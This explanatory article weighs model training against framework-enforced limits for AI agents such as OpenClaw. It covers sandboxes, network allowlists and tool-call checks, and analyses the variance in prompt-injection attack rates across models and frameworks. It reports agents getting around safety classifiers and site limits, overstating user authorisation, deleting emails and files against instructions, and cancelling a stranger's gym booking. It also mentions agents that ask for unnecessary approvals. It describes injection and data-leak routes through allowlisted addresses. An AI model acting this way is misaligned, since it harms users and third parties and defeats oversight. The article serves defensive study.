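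Well-meaning operators pose a different problem, because the model has to infer what they meant to permit. It may assume too much permission. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases it started helper agents with those checks turned off. These events occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, as the model tried to finish the user's task. Models can also be too cautious, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises operators whose agents ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. Asking when unsure helps only if the model notices that it is unsure and someone is there to answer.

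Sometimes the information a model gets is false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Because the network limit had failed, the remaining protection was the models' judgment, which was based on a false description.

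Operators can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, but this matters most for those who intend harm, because someone who only wants help with a club blog has little reason to do it.

### Findings that would count against this view

If a model stays safe wherever it runs, one that behaves well in its developer's tests should also behave well in an unfamiliar framework, with new tools and no safety text in the prompt. This view would be doubtful if such models took harmful actions there as often as models with little safety training, or if models trained specifically on tool calls still refused requests in words while carrying them out.

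Some existing results support building safety into the model. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety paragraph in its prompt and 31% without it, so much of its good conduct depended on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 95% to 80%. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API alone. An operator who connects the model to another framework has no such instructions unless the operator or the framework's developers write them.

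## The case for enforcing limits in code outside the model

People who want most of the safety work done in the framework point out that a trained model follows an instruction with some probability, whereas a program can't take an action it lacks permission for. They accept that better training reduces harmful tool calls, but nobody can promise that it will eliminate them, and a single failure can do lasting damage if it wipes a disk or emails a membership list to a stranger.

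### A thousand actions

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one action out of every thousand, and each action is independent of the others. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

A complex job can take dozens of tool calls, so a busy agent could reach 1,000 actions within a few weeks. If training cuts the error rate to one in 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one error over those 1,000 actions falls to about 10%, but it returns to 63% if the agent does ten times as much work. Keeping the chance at 1% over 1,000 actions would require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

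The average is one mistake per 1,000 actions, but real mistakes cluster in certain situations, as they did in the injection tests of Opus 4.5, so some operators will see several and others none.

A bug in a sandbox can also let through what its author meant to stop. But the same bug usually produces the same failure each time, so a developer who finds it can fix it and add a test. A model is less predictable and may break a rule after obeying it 999 times.

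### Instructions that drop out of the prompt

The calculation assumes that the rule is in the model's context every time it acts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac Mini hosting it, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds that she had repeatedly ordered the agent to stop.

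The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the framework shortens a long conversation to make room for more. Yue believes her instruction was lost in the process, and she called relying on it a "rookie mistake". She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but wasn't sure she had found them all, so compaction may not be the only cause.

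An access key that allowed the agent to read mail but not delete it would have prevented the deletions, whatever their cause. Compaction can't remove such a limit, because the limit was never in the prompt.

Professional developers have had similar accidents. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organizations, then surveyed 80 more. One interviewee described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, helper agents that each take on part of a job. The sub-agents ran out of room in their prompts, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. Another interviewee said teams knew the dangers but "run with our eyes closed" for efficiency.

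Lyu and colleagues advise developers to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt by checking tool calls in code, giving the agent only the access it needs, using sandboxes and requiring a person's authorization. About 81% of survey respondents rated this advice effective, though that figure measures professional opinion rather than accidents prevented. The home directory story comes from a single interviewee, but it closely matches Yue's account. In both cases, the agent had been told what not to do and apparently lost the instruction when there was too much text to keep.

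### Sandboxes for files and processes

NemoClaw is an open-source package from the chipmaker NVIDIA that runs OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and some other agents inside a sandbox. NVIDIA describes it as an early preview for one trusted operator on one computer. It is an example of OpenClaw running under much stricter limits.

Suppose the walking club's agent reads the bus timetable with the hidden sentence and tries to open the settings folder in the operator's home directory. OpenClaw, which itself runs inside the sandbox, passes the model's request to the operating system, which checks the location against a short list. The list lets the agent read and write in its own working folder and a temporary folder, and read system folders but not change them. The operator's home directory isn't on the list, so the request fails and the model receives an error message. The request would fail whether it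 resulted from a planted instruction, a misunderstanding or the model's own plan.

The sandbox also runs the agent's programs under a separate user account with few privileges, and it restricts their attempts to gain more or to start so many processes that the computer stalls. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening*, the company removed compilers and a network-probing tool from the sandbox because an agent rarely needs them and an attacker might use them. The operator has to recreate the sandbox to change the process limits or the list of folders, so an agent can't loosen them during a job.

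NemoClaw also keeps the access keys for model providers outside the sandbox. The agent holds only a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox swaps in the real key when it forwards an approved request. Planted text can't make the agent reveal a key it doesn't have. Some chat connections, such as WhatsApp, lack this protection because they keep their login details inside the sandbox.

NVIDIA's documentation says the Linux feature behind the folder rules works on a "best-effort basis", so the protection may be weaker on some computers. A sandbox also can't protect what the operator puts inside it. If the club copies its membership list into the agent's working folder, the agent can read, change or delete the list.

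### Network allowlists

A sandbox that blocks every connection would be safer still, but the agent couldn't reach its model provider or look anything up online. NemoClaw therefore allows connections to a few addresses and blocks the rest. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* gives the baseline list, shown here as of October 2026.

| Address | Purpose | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| integrate.api.nvidia.com | NVIDIA's model service | Send text to models and list the models available |
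| clawhub.ai | OpenClaw add-ons | Read and send |
| openclaw.ai | OpenClaw's own services | Read and send |
| catalog.openclaw.ai | OpenClaw's catalog | Read |
| docs.openclaw.ai | Documentation | Read |
| registry.npmjs.org | Installing plugins | Read |

Each entry also names the programs that may use it. When a program inside the sandbox tries to connect to an address, the check works like this:

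1. OpenShell, the NVIDIA software that enforces the limits, intercepts the connection.
2. It identifies the program from the operating system's records and checks a digital fingerprint of the program's file, so a different program can't pass by taking an approved name.
3. It looks for an entry that matches both the program and the address.
4. For many entries, it also inspects the request itself, and can allow the agent to read a page but not to send anything.
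5. If nothing matches, it blocks the connection, records the attempt and asks the operator whether to allow it.

An approved address stays on the list until the operator destroys and recreates the sandbox, so the list can grow with use, much as permissions do in most of the agents that Wang and colleagues studied.

Most people who install NemoClaw will start with a longer list of allowed sites than the baseline. The operator chooses a tier during setup, and the default, "Balanced", adds web search and several sites for downloading software and models. NVIDIA warns that packages from some of these sites may contain malicious code. At the loosest setting, "Personal", any program in the sandbox can send data to almost any website without asking, so the network rules would do little to stop a leak.

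The baseline has become stricter. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Network Policies* allowed every kind of request to GitHub and let any program in the sandbox send messages through any Telegram bot. An attacker could, in principle, have planted instructions for the agent to send a file's contents through the attacker's own bot. NVIDIA has since removed both services from the baseline, so operators who want them must add them.

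Removing two addresses doesn't solve the general problem. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* warns that data can leave through any address on the allowlist. Even under a read-only rule, a program can hide a few words of private text in the web address it requests. An allowlist mainly reduces the number of places where an attacker could collect the data.

### Rules checked before each tool call

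Sandboxes and allowlists limit which folders, programs and addresses an agent can use. A rule that checks tool calls can be more specific: for example, it can let the agent read any file in a project but require it to ask before deleting one.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program of this kind that plugs into OpenClaw and several other agents. It checks each tool call against a written list of rules before anything runs. The rules allow the call, deny it or leave the decision to a person. AgentWall then runs or refuses the call and records the request, the decision and the outcome. In Aravind's tests, the check took about 0.2 milliseconds on average, far less time than most commands take to run.

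Aravind tested AgentWall's default rules on 14 tool calls, and 13 got the intended result. For instance, AgentWall refused to hand over passwords and access keys, and asked before installing software. The exception was a command to delete a folder called /tmp/test. AgentWall should have asked first but refused outright, because a rule against deleting the whole disk, written as "/" on Linux and Mac computers, also matched every folder whose full path starts with "/". This mistake was safe, but a small error in the other direction would have let a dangerous command through. The test shows that the mechanism works, but with only 14 calls, all chosen by AgentWall's developer, it gives little evidence of how often the rules would miss something.

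Rules about single calls also miss harm that builds up over several. An agent allowed to read the membership list and post on the blog can leak the list by doing one after the other. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter method. The agent writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Scala instead of calling tools one at a time, and a compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs.

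Odersky and colleagues tested a system that gives agents private data in a sealed wrapper. An agent's program can sort a membership list or count the members in each village, but only with functions that have no access to files or the network. The results also stay in the wrapper until someone with permission opens it. If the program tries to copy a member's address into a blog post, the compiler rejects it. They found that agents could write code under these restrictions with no significant loss in performance on their tasks. Whoever sets up the system must decide which data is private and supply tools that keep it in the wrapper.

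### How many safety rules fit into code

A framework can enforce a safety rule only if someone has stated it precisely, and researchers often leave their rules vague or unstated. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. In 61% of them, the agent received no safety rules and had to guess what the researchers would count as safe. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term, so 85% in total had no requirement that anyone could verify. In one benchmark, two almost identical questions about a sales lead had opposite correct answers, with one request treated as a breach of privacy and the other as routine.

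Hong and colleagues then took three benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs: an airline booking assistant, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. The first two came with written rules. The third had none, so the researchers generated a set with language models. Of the 126 rules that applied to the agents' behavior, ordinary code could enforce 93, or 74%. For 88 of those 93, a simple check was enough. The airline benchmark, for example, told the agent in its prompt not to cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, but the cancellation tool would do it anyway. A few lines in the tool fix this:

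```
when the model asks to cancel a ticket:
    if the ticket belongs to another customer, refuse and say why
    if any part of the trip has already been flown, refuse and say why
    otherwise, cancel the ticket
```

People often worry that checks in code outside the model get in the way of useful work. Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without the checks, keeping the full list of rules in the prompt both times.

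| Benchmark | Model | Tasks with a broken rule, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, with a user trying to break the rules | GPT-5 | 62% | — | — |

With the checks on, rule violations fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because the researchers counted only violations that the checks could block. The number of completed tasks is more informative. It rose in every comparison, although the gains on the airline benchmark were small enough to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that when a check gives a reason for refusing an action, the model can try something else instead of finishing the task wrongly.

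The table also supports the case for training. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of airline tasks with a broken rule from 52% to 20%, and newer models may well do better still. But the simple checks removed the rest with very little downside, and a developer can use both a better model and a cancellation tool that checks the date.

The 74% is harder to interpret for OpenClaw. All five benchmarks with verifiable rules that applied across tasks were for agents with a narrow job, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. An airline assistant has a short list of tools, so its developers can go through them one by one. OpenClaw can run any command on the computer, and nobody can list in advance everything its users might reasonably want or regret.

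### Content, rule-writing and workarounds

Some of the airline assistant's remaining rules depended on the meaning of words. One barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asked for it. Code can't reliably recognize an explicit request. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This would work but would annoy customers who ask in a normal way.

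If NemoClaw's operator adds Slack to the allowlist, the agent can post anything to any channel its access key covers. A cap on the number of posts would limit the damage without any need to check their content.

Someone also has to write the rules and know enough to get them right. Hong and colleagues left ten medical rules out of their experiment because they lacked the expertise to write them, including rules about the correct dosage units for different drugs. The walking club's secretary is unlikely to write any rules. For most people who install an agent at home, the only enforced limits will be the ones the framework's developers switched on.

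Agents also sometimes look for ways around limits. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had worked around restrictions on websites during tests and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a flaw that let it bypass a ban on broadcasting messages.

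These cases weaken the claim that code outside the model enforces limits "whatever the model decides". The claim holds best when the agent has no means of taking an action, for example because its mail key doesn't permit deletion or its computer has no internet connection. It holds less well for filters that try to recognize bad requests, since a capable agent can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Removing access the agent doesn't need is stronger protection than filtering, but filters are often still necessary because an agent needs some access to be useful.

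Another reason for developers to hesitate is that safeguards can outlive their purpose. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that rules and fallbacks they had built for weaker models became "shackles" once the models improved. They were mostly talking about code that compensates for a model's poor planning, and it makes sense to remove that code when planning improves. The same reasoning doesn't apply to limits on access, because a better model has no more need than a worse one to delete the user's home directory, and it may be better at finding a gap in the rules.

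## The case for permissive defaults and a responsible operator

NVIDIA's NemoClaw starts OpenClaw inside a sandbox with a short list of permitted websites. OpenClaw's own developers deliberately leave both out of a new installation. They see OpenClaw as a personal assistant that works for one person on that person's own computer, and they think its owner should decide how much it may do. In security guidance that was online in May 2026, they wrote that running commands without approval prompts is "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

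### One trusted operator

The guidance assumes one trusted operator for each gateway, OpenClaw's central program. Anyone who can log in to the gateway or edit its settings file counts as trusted. OpenClaw isn't designed to protect people who share a gateway from one another. If six committee members of the walking club can message the same agent, each can make it use all its tools, including on files and accounts that belong to the others. Separate chat histories give them some privacy but don't divide up the agent's permissions. The developers advise people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways, ideally on separate computers.

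Under these assumptions, the default command settings (security "full", ask "off") make sense, because an approval prompt could only go to the owner who gave the agent the job. In February 2026, OpenClaw's developers added a note explaining that approvals reduce the risk of accidents but do not separate one user from another.

The settings give the agent a lot of power. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns that with the agent's file-editing tools turned off, commands can still create, edit or delete files wherever the computer allows it. An operator who turns those tools off might wrongly assume that the agent can now only read files.

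The same guidance tells operators to "start with the smallest access that still works" and widen it as they gain confidence. The default command settings do the opposite, so operators who want to follow this advice have to change them first.

### The audit and the hardened configuration

The developers offer two main aids to operators who want a safer setup. One is the command `openclaw security audit`, which looks for risky settings. It checks whether strangers can message the agent, whether other computers can reach the gateway, whether other users can read its files, and whether the operator has configured a sandbox but left it off. With `--fix`, it also repairs a few problems by restricting open group chats, hiding sensitive text in logs and tightening file permissions.

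The repairs don't include the command settings. The audit flags security "full", but the developers call this "a broad posture warning, not proof of a bug". They advise changing the setting only if the operator needs approvals or an allowlist.

The other aid is a "hardened baseline" that an operator can copy into the settings file. It blocks all commands, file tools and automation tools, and stops the agent from starting helper agents. In WhatsApp groups, the agent replies only when someone mentions it. The walking club's agent would be much safer with these settings, but it couldn't open the file of notes. Someone would have to paste the notes into the chat and probably copy the finished post to the blog. The developers suggest starting with this baseline and turning tools back on for agents the operator trusts.

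### Reports that the project closes

Security researchers send the project reports of possible flaws. The developers list several kinds that they usually close without action unless the reporter demonstrates a way past a real boundary:

- prompt injection that doesn't get around a policy, a login or a sandbox
- attacks that assume hostile people are sharing one gateway
- complaints that a logged-in operator can read the chat history of other sessions
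- missing web protections on a gateway that only its own computer can reach

There is a good argument for the first item. Any agent that reads web pages may sometimes follow instructions planted in them, and OpenClaw's developers can't fix the model. If they treated every successful injection as a flaw in their code, they would have many reports they could never resolve.

But under this rule, a successful attack on a default installation may not count as a vulnerability. Suppose the hidden sentence in the bus timetable makes the walking club's agent upload its settings folder, giving the attacker the club's access keys. With the sandbox and prompts off, the attack may not need to get around anything, so the developers would probably close the report. If the sandbox had been on and the agent had escaped from it, the same theft would count as a vulnerability. A low number of confirmed vulnerabilities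 is therefore weak evidence that the default setup is safe.

### When the default changed, and why

The sample policy file with "deny" and "on-miss" isn't reliable evidence of what the default was. It first appeared on 18 January 2026, and OpenClaw's documentation still included it in May, after the default had changed to running commands without a prompt. The code and release notes are a better record of the default over time.

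| Date in 2026 | What changed | Likely effect if the operator changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| January | For commands on the gateway or a paired device, the built-in policy went from "deny" to "allowlist", with a prompt for anything unlisted | Little or none, because commands went to the "sandbox" option instead |
| February | The documentation warned that with the sandbox off, as it was by default, that option ran commands directly on the computer | No prompts |
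| Early March | Version 2026.3.2 gave new local installations a messaging-only set of tools | New agents could chat but not run commands |
| 31 March | Version 2026.3.31 sent commands to a sandbox only if one existed | Commands could now fall under the gateway's approval rules |
| 2 April | Version 2026.4.2 set security to "full" and ask to "off" | No prompts |

The January row comes from OpenClaw's *fix*, a code change, so the sample file did briefly match the built-in policy, but an untouched installation didn't use that policy.

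The developers gave no reason for the April change in the OpenClaw release notes, but the two previous releases suggest one. The new routing in version 2026.3.31 closed the path that had let commands avoid the approval rules (OpenClaw, 2026), so people who had never seen an approval prompt could now get one. The approval system also had serious bugs. According to the notes for version 2026.4.1 (OpenClaw, 2026), some requests timed out when they shouldn't have, scheduled jobs got stuck with nobody to approve them, and "always allow" had been working like "allow once". The new default arrived in the next release. The developers may have wanted to restore the behavior people were used to, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

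The March restriction also seems to have been short-lived. CoClaw, a community site about OpenClaw, calls the restriction a safer default but describes users' complaints that their agent had turned into a chatbot. By September, OpenClaw's documentation again described an assistant that runs commands from the start.

### Why someone might want no prompts

The complaints in March point to the main reason for permissive defaults. People install OpenClaw to get things done, and an agent that stops for approval can't do much while its owner is asleep. *The Lobster in the Machine*, an article from the United Nations University, reports that one developer's agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email overnight. It also mentions a man whose agent, on its own initiative, set up a dating profile for him and began screening matches. Both agents were free to act without checking first, but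 only the developer had asked for the result.

Approval prompts may also protect people less than they seem to. A person who faces dozens of them in one job may start approving them without reading them. OpenClaw's developers call asking a person first "noisy for busy agents".

The owner is also better placed than OpenClaw's developers to judge whether the agent should ask before each command. The developers can't tell whether a new user has put the agent on an empty spare laptop or on the machine that holds the family's tax records. An extra prompt adds little protection on the spare laptop or inside a sandbox like NVIDIA's.

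Finally, people should be free to run their own software as they like. The developers' stated principle is that OpenClaw "should protect people without taking away operator choice". When they announced version 2.0, they wrote that the project belongs to the people who use it and help build it.

These last two reasons support having a no-prompt mode, but they don't explain why it should be the default. If prompts were on at first and one command turned them off, an owner who knew the machine would lose about a minute but no freedom. People who keep the default often haven't thought about what is on the computer. The case for the current default therefore depends on usefulness and on how little protection prompts give in practice.

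The developers accept part of this criticism. In their post introducing the optional auto mode, they call the no-prompt mode "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and add that it is useful only when the environment is already trusted. They still turn it on by default in OpenClaw, without knowing whether a user's environment is trusted.

### Operators who aren't experts

A responsible operator has to understand the risks, and many don't. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Shea-Blymyer, who credits OpenClaw's developers with trying to keep users alert but considers the security problems too technical for most average users to fully understand. He also says that the same access makes an agent both interesting and dangerous. Krebs on Security (2026) describes these assistants as blurring the line between "ninja hacker and novice code jockey".

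The developers respond by pointing to the documentation, the audit and the hardened baseline. These help operators who look for them, but someone who doesn't know that an agent can follow instructions in an email has no reason to look.

The project is also reaching out to less technical people. For version 2.0, the developers removed or simplified many setup steps and moved the rest out of the initial installation, so that new users could get to a first conversation sooner. One of their suggested uses is an agent that watches a parent's inbox for messages from school. That is a sensible use, but it means that an agent that can run any command on the family computer reads text from outsiders.

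### Other people bear some of the harm

An owner can accept a risk to their own files, but not a risk to a stranger. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user into a class at an Australian gym (*11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, 2026). The agent found that the booking site didn't check who was canceling a reservation. It tested this by canceling the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list, then told its user that they had moved from fourth place to third.

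The gym's website should have refused the request. A confirmation prompt might not have helped, because the user answering it was the one who would gain a place, but it would at least have given the user a chance to say no. The trusted-operator model doesn't address this kind of harm. It determines who may give the agent orders, and the person who lost the reservation had no say in that.

### Agents read text from strangers

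The responsible-operator model also depends on instructions coming from the operator, but much of the text an agent reads comes from other people. Agents that joined Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, installed a routine that fetched instructions from the site about every four hours and followed them. Willison pointed out that the agents' owners had to hope that the site's owner stayed honest and that nobody broke into the site.

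OpenClaw's developers do restrict who can start a conversation with the agent. By default, a stranger who sends it a direct message has to wait until the operator approves them, according to OpenClaw's August introduction to the software. But strangers' text can still reach the model in other ways. If an approved member of a group chat replies to a stranger's message, the model also reads the quoted message by default. A setting can filter out such text, and the developers treat reports about this behavior as suggestions for improvement, not as security flaws.

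For the remaining risk, the developers recommend sandboxes and recent models trained to resist planted instructions. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, from February, says that a sandbox isn't perfect but limits the damage "when the model does something dumb". That is a good argument for having one on by default. The developers leave it off because they trust the operator, but that doesn't help when the model gets its instructions from someone else.

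### What version 2.0 changed

OpenClaw 2.0, also numbered 2026.8.1, came out in August 2026 after nearly seven weeks without a release. It contained more than 16,000 sets of code changes from 933 contributors, and many of the changes concerned security. The table draws on the release's security notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026).

| Area | What version 2.0 added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
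| Access | A choice of read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session | Older sessions keep their previous permissions |
| Approvals | An approval for a script no longer holds if someone changes the script; operators can approve a recurring job once and revoke that later | Sessions with full access still run without prompts |
| Sandbox | Better separation between workspaces and between guests | Commands still run directly on the computer by default |
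| Passwords and keys | A store that can put a password into an approved web request without showing it to the model | The store isn't encrypted on disk, and this protection covers only some kinds of request |
| Text from the web | Labels that mark it as untrusted before the model reads it | The model can still follow it |
| Plugins | A review of the access a plugin wants, repeated if an update wants more | Bundled plugins skip the review, and older ones keep the access they had |

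TechSpot called the security improvements big and noted that the sandbox was still off. Most of the new protections make OpenClaw safer for people who use them. A few, such as the labels on web text, need no action from the operator, but the central choice about commands did not change.

At least one default has since become more permissive. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, as of October 2026 an agent with access to the messaging tool can take a request in one chat service and send messages in another without special permission. For example, a question in the browser app could lead to a post in the walking club's Discord channel. Operators who had explicitly blocked this kept the restriction when they upgraded, while those who had left the setting alone got the new default.

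## How much of an agent's safety comes from the model and how much from the framework

An operator who wants a safer agent can switch to a better-trained model or move the same model to another framework. In 2026, several research teams tested both options by running a range of models in a range of frameworks. They gave every combination the same tasks, with something harmful planted in them, and counted how often the harm followed. Their results differ widely. The framework accounts for less than 1% of the variation in one team's results but matters about twice as much as the model in another's.

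### The same model in different frameworks

Wei and colleagues tested five models on OpenClaw and one of them in two other frameworks. Their benchmark has 120 cases from five lines of work, including finance, law and healthcare. They ran each case three times with each combination of model and framework, for 2,520 runs in all. On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the safest of the five models, and 75.0% of the time against GPT-5.1, the least safe. The researchers also tested Sonnet on Nanobot, a lightweight framework with similar tools, and on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed package for OpenClaw.

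| Framework running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attacks in skill files | Attacks in emails | Attacks in web pages | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

Changing the model moved the result by 35 points, and changing the framework moved it by less than nine. OpenClaw did no better with sandboxing than without it.

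That last result is only weak evidence against sandboxes. The percentages for NemoClaw and Nanobot match 33 and 35 successes out of 72 cases, although the total number of runs implies that every framework was tested on all 120. With 72 cases, gaps of six to nine points could easily arise by chance. The test also included little that the sandbox could block. Wei and colleagues intercepted everything the agent tried to send to the outside world, and they counted an attack as successful if, for example, the attacker's text appeared in a draft email or replaced a value in a trusted file. NemoClaw's limits on websites and folders don't stop an agent from writing the wrong thing in a draft it is allowed to edit.

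*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Each of its 128 test cases combined a harmless task with a hostile instruction in something the agent would read while doing it. The researchers ran four models in OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Nanobot, and two more in OpenClaw alone, for 14 pairings in all. Attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The model completed the harmless task in at least 92% of runs in all three frameworks, so it was not safer in Nanobot merely because it got less done.

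Nanobot had the highest attack rate of the three frameworks in one experiment and the lowest average in the other. The two experiments used different models, cases and software versions, so neither result gives a reliable ranking of frameworks.

Bai and colleagues looked at individual runs to explain OpenClaw's higher attack rate. In one case, GLM-5.2 handed over newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but refused the matching request in Nanobot. They suggest that the frameworks give the model different information about where a request came from and who authorized it, though a few runs can't prove this. They also ran OpenClaw at its lowest "thinking" setting and left the models' other controls at their providers' defaults, so some of the higher attack rate may come from limiting how much the model could reason.

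### Splitting the variation in twelve attack rates

Bai and colleagues ran four models in all three frameworks, so their results can be used to estimate how much the model and the framework each contribute to safety. The table gives the attack success rates for these models, with averages added.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 54.0 | 65.4 | 37.3 | 52.2 |
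| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 14.8 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| Framework's average | 55.2 | 42.4 | 33.0 | 43.5 |

The calculation below is this reference's own and does not appear in *HarnessRisk*. It uses analysis of variance, a standard method that measures how far numbers lie from their average by squaring the distances and adding them up. The sums use unrounded averages.

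1. **All the variation.** Subtract the overall average, 43.5, from each of the 12 rates, square the results and add them. The total is about 5,372.
2. **The model's part.** Do the same with the four model averages, then multiply by three because each model appears three times: 3 × (8.7² + 13.2² + 23.7² + 19.3²) ≈ 3,544.
3. **The framework's part.** Do the same with the three framework averages, multiplying by four: 4 × (11.7² + 1.1² + 10.5²) ≈ 995.
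4. **The pairing's part.** Subtract both from the total: 5,372 − 3,544 − 995 = 833.

The model accounts for about 66% of the total, the framework for 18.5% and the particular pairing for 15.5%. The pairing's share covers results that the averages don't predict. For example, going by the averages, GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw should have an attack rate of about 42% (30.4 + 55.2 − 43.5), but the measured rate was 54.7%. This share also includes random variation between runs.

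The shares come from only twelve numbers and change a lot when one model is left out. Without Kimi K2.6, the model's share falls to 46% and the framework's rises to 24%. Without GLM-5.2, the model's share rises to 76% and the framework's falls to 10%. The model has the largest share in both cases and in the full sample, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

### Why the framework's share ranges from under 1% to over half

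*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure in which an agent receives a genuine tool result that belongs to a different task. An agent asked to cancel order 2941 might receive the status of order 1837 and cancel that one instead. The study tested eight models in three frameworks on seven kinds of work and checked whether each run ended in an error, such as the wrong order being canceled. The model accounted for 74% of the variation in the results and the framework for 0.7%. Claude Opus 5 had an average error rate of 2%, while DeepSeek V4-Pro had one of 97%. The averages for the three frameworks were all between 61% and 69%.

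The model also mattered more than the framework in *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents. The researchers collected 384 software projects containing hidden malicious code and asked agents to do ordinary programming work in them. Switching models within one framework changed the attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while switching frameworks with the same model changed it by at most 9.1 points, and by fewer than three for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Yang and colleagues advise developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing an agent for its tools.

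For agents that operate websites, the order reverses. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in six web-agent frameworks with their recommended default settings. They used 505 attacks, including harmful requests from users, instructions planted in pages and deceptive page designs. They also made a harmless version of each task so they could exclude cases where the agent couldn't have done the task anyway. GPT-4o avoided 83.8% of the remaining attacks in the Agent-E framework but only 42.9% in Skyvern 2.0. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average of the seven models but did worse than GPT-4o in Agent-E.

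Applying the same arithmetic to the 42 rates that Wu and colleagues published gives the framework the largest share.

| Experiment | Kind of agent | Model's share | Framework's share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues | Agents built with programming libraries | 74% | 0.7% | 25% |
| Bai and colleagues | Personal assistants | 66% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Web agents | 27% | 54% | 19% |

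Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of frameworks. Zhi and colleagues compared LangGraph, LlamaIndex and OpenAI's Agents SDK, all libraries for building agents. None of them, as tested, reliably caught a result from the wrong task, so the comparison could show little difference between them. Yang and colleagues used a single tool protocol for all four of their frameworks, which makes the comparison cleaner but removes one way frameworks differ.

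The web agents had much less in common. Some give the model a page's text and others a screenshot. Some have one model plan the whole job, while Agent-E divides the planning among several roles. Results varied widely even between two versions of the same project, with Skyvern 1.0 avoiding 78.2% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 only 58.0%. Skyvern 2.0 was also the most capable of the six frameworks. It could handle 85% of the tasks, compared with 61% for Agent-E, so an operator choosing by usefulness alone might pick one of the least safe frameworks.

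Some web agents also acted unsafely when nobody had planted any hostile text. On a page for choosing courses, for example, an agent might fill in a credit card field even though its task didn't involve payment. Wu and colleagues attribute this to frameworks that don't check whether an action is needed for the user's goal before carrying it out. A model may be more likely to detect a problem when a page tells it to ignore its instructions than when a form has an unnecessary field.

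Researchers also differ in what they measure. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that changing the scaffold changes how safe a model appears to be. But Wei and colleagues describe its measures as proxies for safety, not actual harm, so the study is little help in judging what approval prompts, sandboxes or allowlists can prevent.

The range of models matters too. In Zhi and colleagues' test, one model failed 2% of the time and another 97%, and almost any other influence will look small beside a difference that large. The percentages attributed to models and frameworks therefore depend on how much the chosen models differed from one another compared with the chosen frameworks, and aren't fixed properties of AI agents.

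### Strong models, weak models and the framework's instructions

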